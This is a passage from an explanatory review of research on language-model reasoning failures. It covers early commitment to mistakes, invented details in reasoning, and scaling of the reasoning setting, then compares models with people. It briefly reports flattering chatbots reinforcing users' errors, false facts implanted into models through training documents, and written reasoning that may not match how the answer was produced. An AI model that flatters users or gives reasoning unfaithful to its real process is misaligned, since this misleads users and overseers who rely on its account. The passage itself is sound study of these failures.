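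Ding and colleagues analysed 293 failed attempts by Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.8-27B, whose reasoning they could read in full. In 68 per cent of them, the decisive mistake appeared within the first two steps. The reasoning contained doubts about this mistake at least once in 89 per cent of attempts, but the models abandoned it in only 7.5 per cent. In 58 attempts the model worked out the correct solution, and in 36 of those it returned to its original mistake. The reasoning also included details that were not on the screen in 74 per cent of attempts.

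These figures understate how well the models correct themselves, because the sample excludes attempts that recovered from an early mistake and solved the puzzle. Invented details were more common in longer reasoning, but longer reasoning has more room for them, and harder puzzles may produce longer reasoning.

Varying the amount of reasoning is a fairer test because it counts successes as well as failures. From the lowest reasoning setting to the highest, Claude Sonnet 5.5 rose from 30 to 74 per cent, GPT-6 Sol from 29 to 53 per cent and GPT-6 Astra from 67 to 83 per cent, while Gemini 3.8 Flash stayed between 30 and 34 per cent. More reasoning therefore prevented far more errors than it caused in three of the four models.

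In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) looked for early commitment by measuring how evenly a model's probabilities were spread over possible next words, rather than by reading its reasoning. In 14 of 23 combinations of model and test, these measurements predicted failure better from an early part of the reasoning than from all of it. That may mean the model had already settled on a wrong approach. But the differences were small, and chance could explain most of them. They were all in the same direction only because the researchers had selected the 14 cases partly by direction.

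### Comparing models with people

Both people and models often treat the information in front of them as complete, but they may do so for different reasons. The Americans who read half of the arguments about a school had no way to know that the rest were missing, whereas many models recognised the gap when told to look for one. Developers also train models to give answers that people like, and Sathyanathan and colleagues think that models may treat agreement as what the user wants. The simulations of flattering chatbots show how that could reinforce a user's mistake.

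Switching reasoning on is more like giving a person more time, as in the experiment on arguments about climate change, than like raising the intelligence that psychologists test. Comparing small and large models is closer to comparing people of different ability, but models from different companies also differ in their training. Even within one family, the results depend on the task. In Madiraju's experiment, the larger Gemma model was less affected by usable inventions than the smaller one, but in Slocum and colleagues' work, larger models were no better at resisting false documents.

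Most of these tests also start afresh with each question, so a model that accepts an invented price does not go on to refine it, as Kelvin refined his estimate of the Earth's age over thirty years. The facts that Slocum and colleagues implanted did last, but the model learned them from thousands of documents rather than concluding them itself.

Written reasoning is also uncertain evidence of what a model has detected. Thoria and colleagues point out that researchers disagree about how closely this reasoning matches the computation that produces the answer. When a model writes that it should ask for a missing fact and then answers anyway, that statement may have had little to do with how the model produced its answer.
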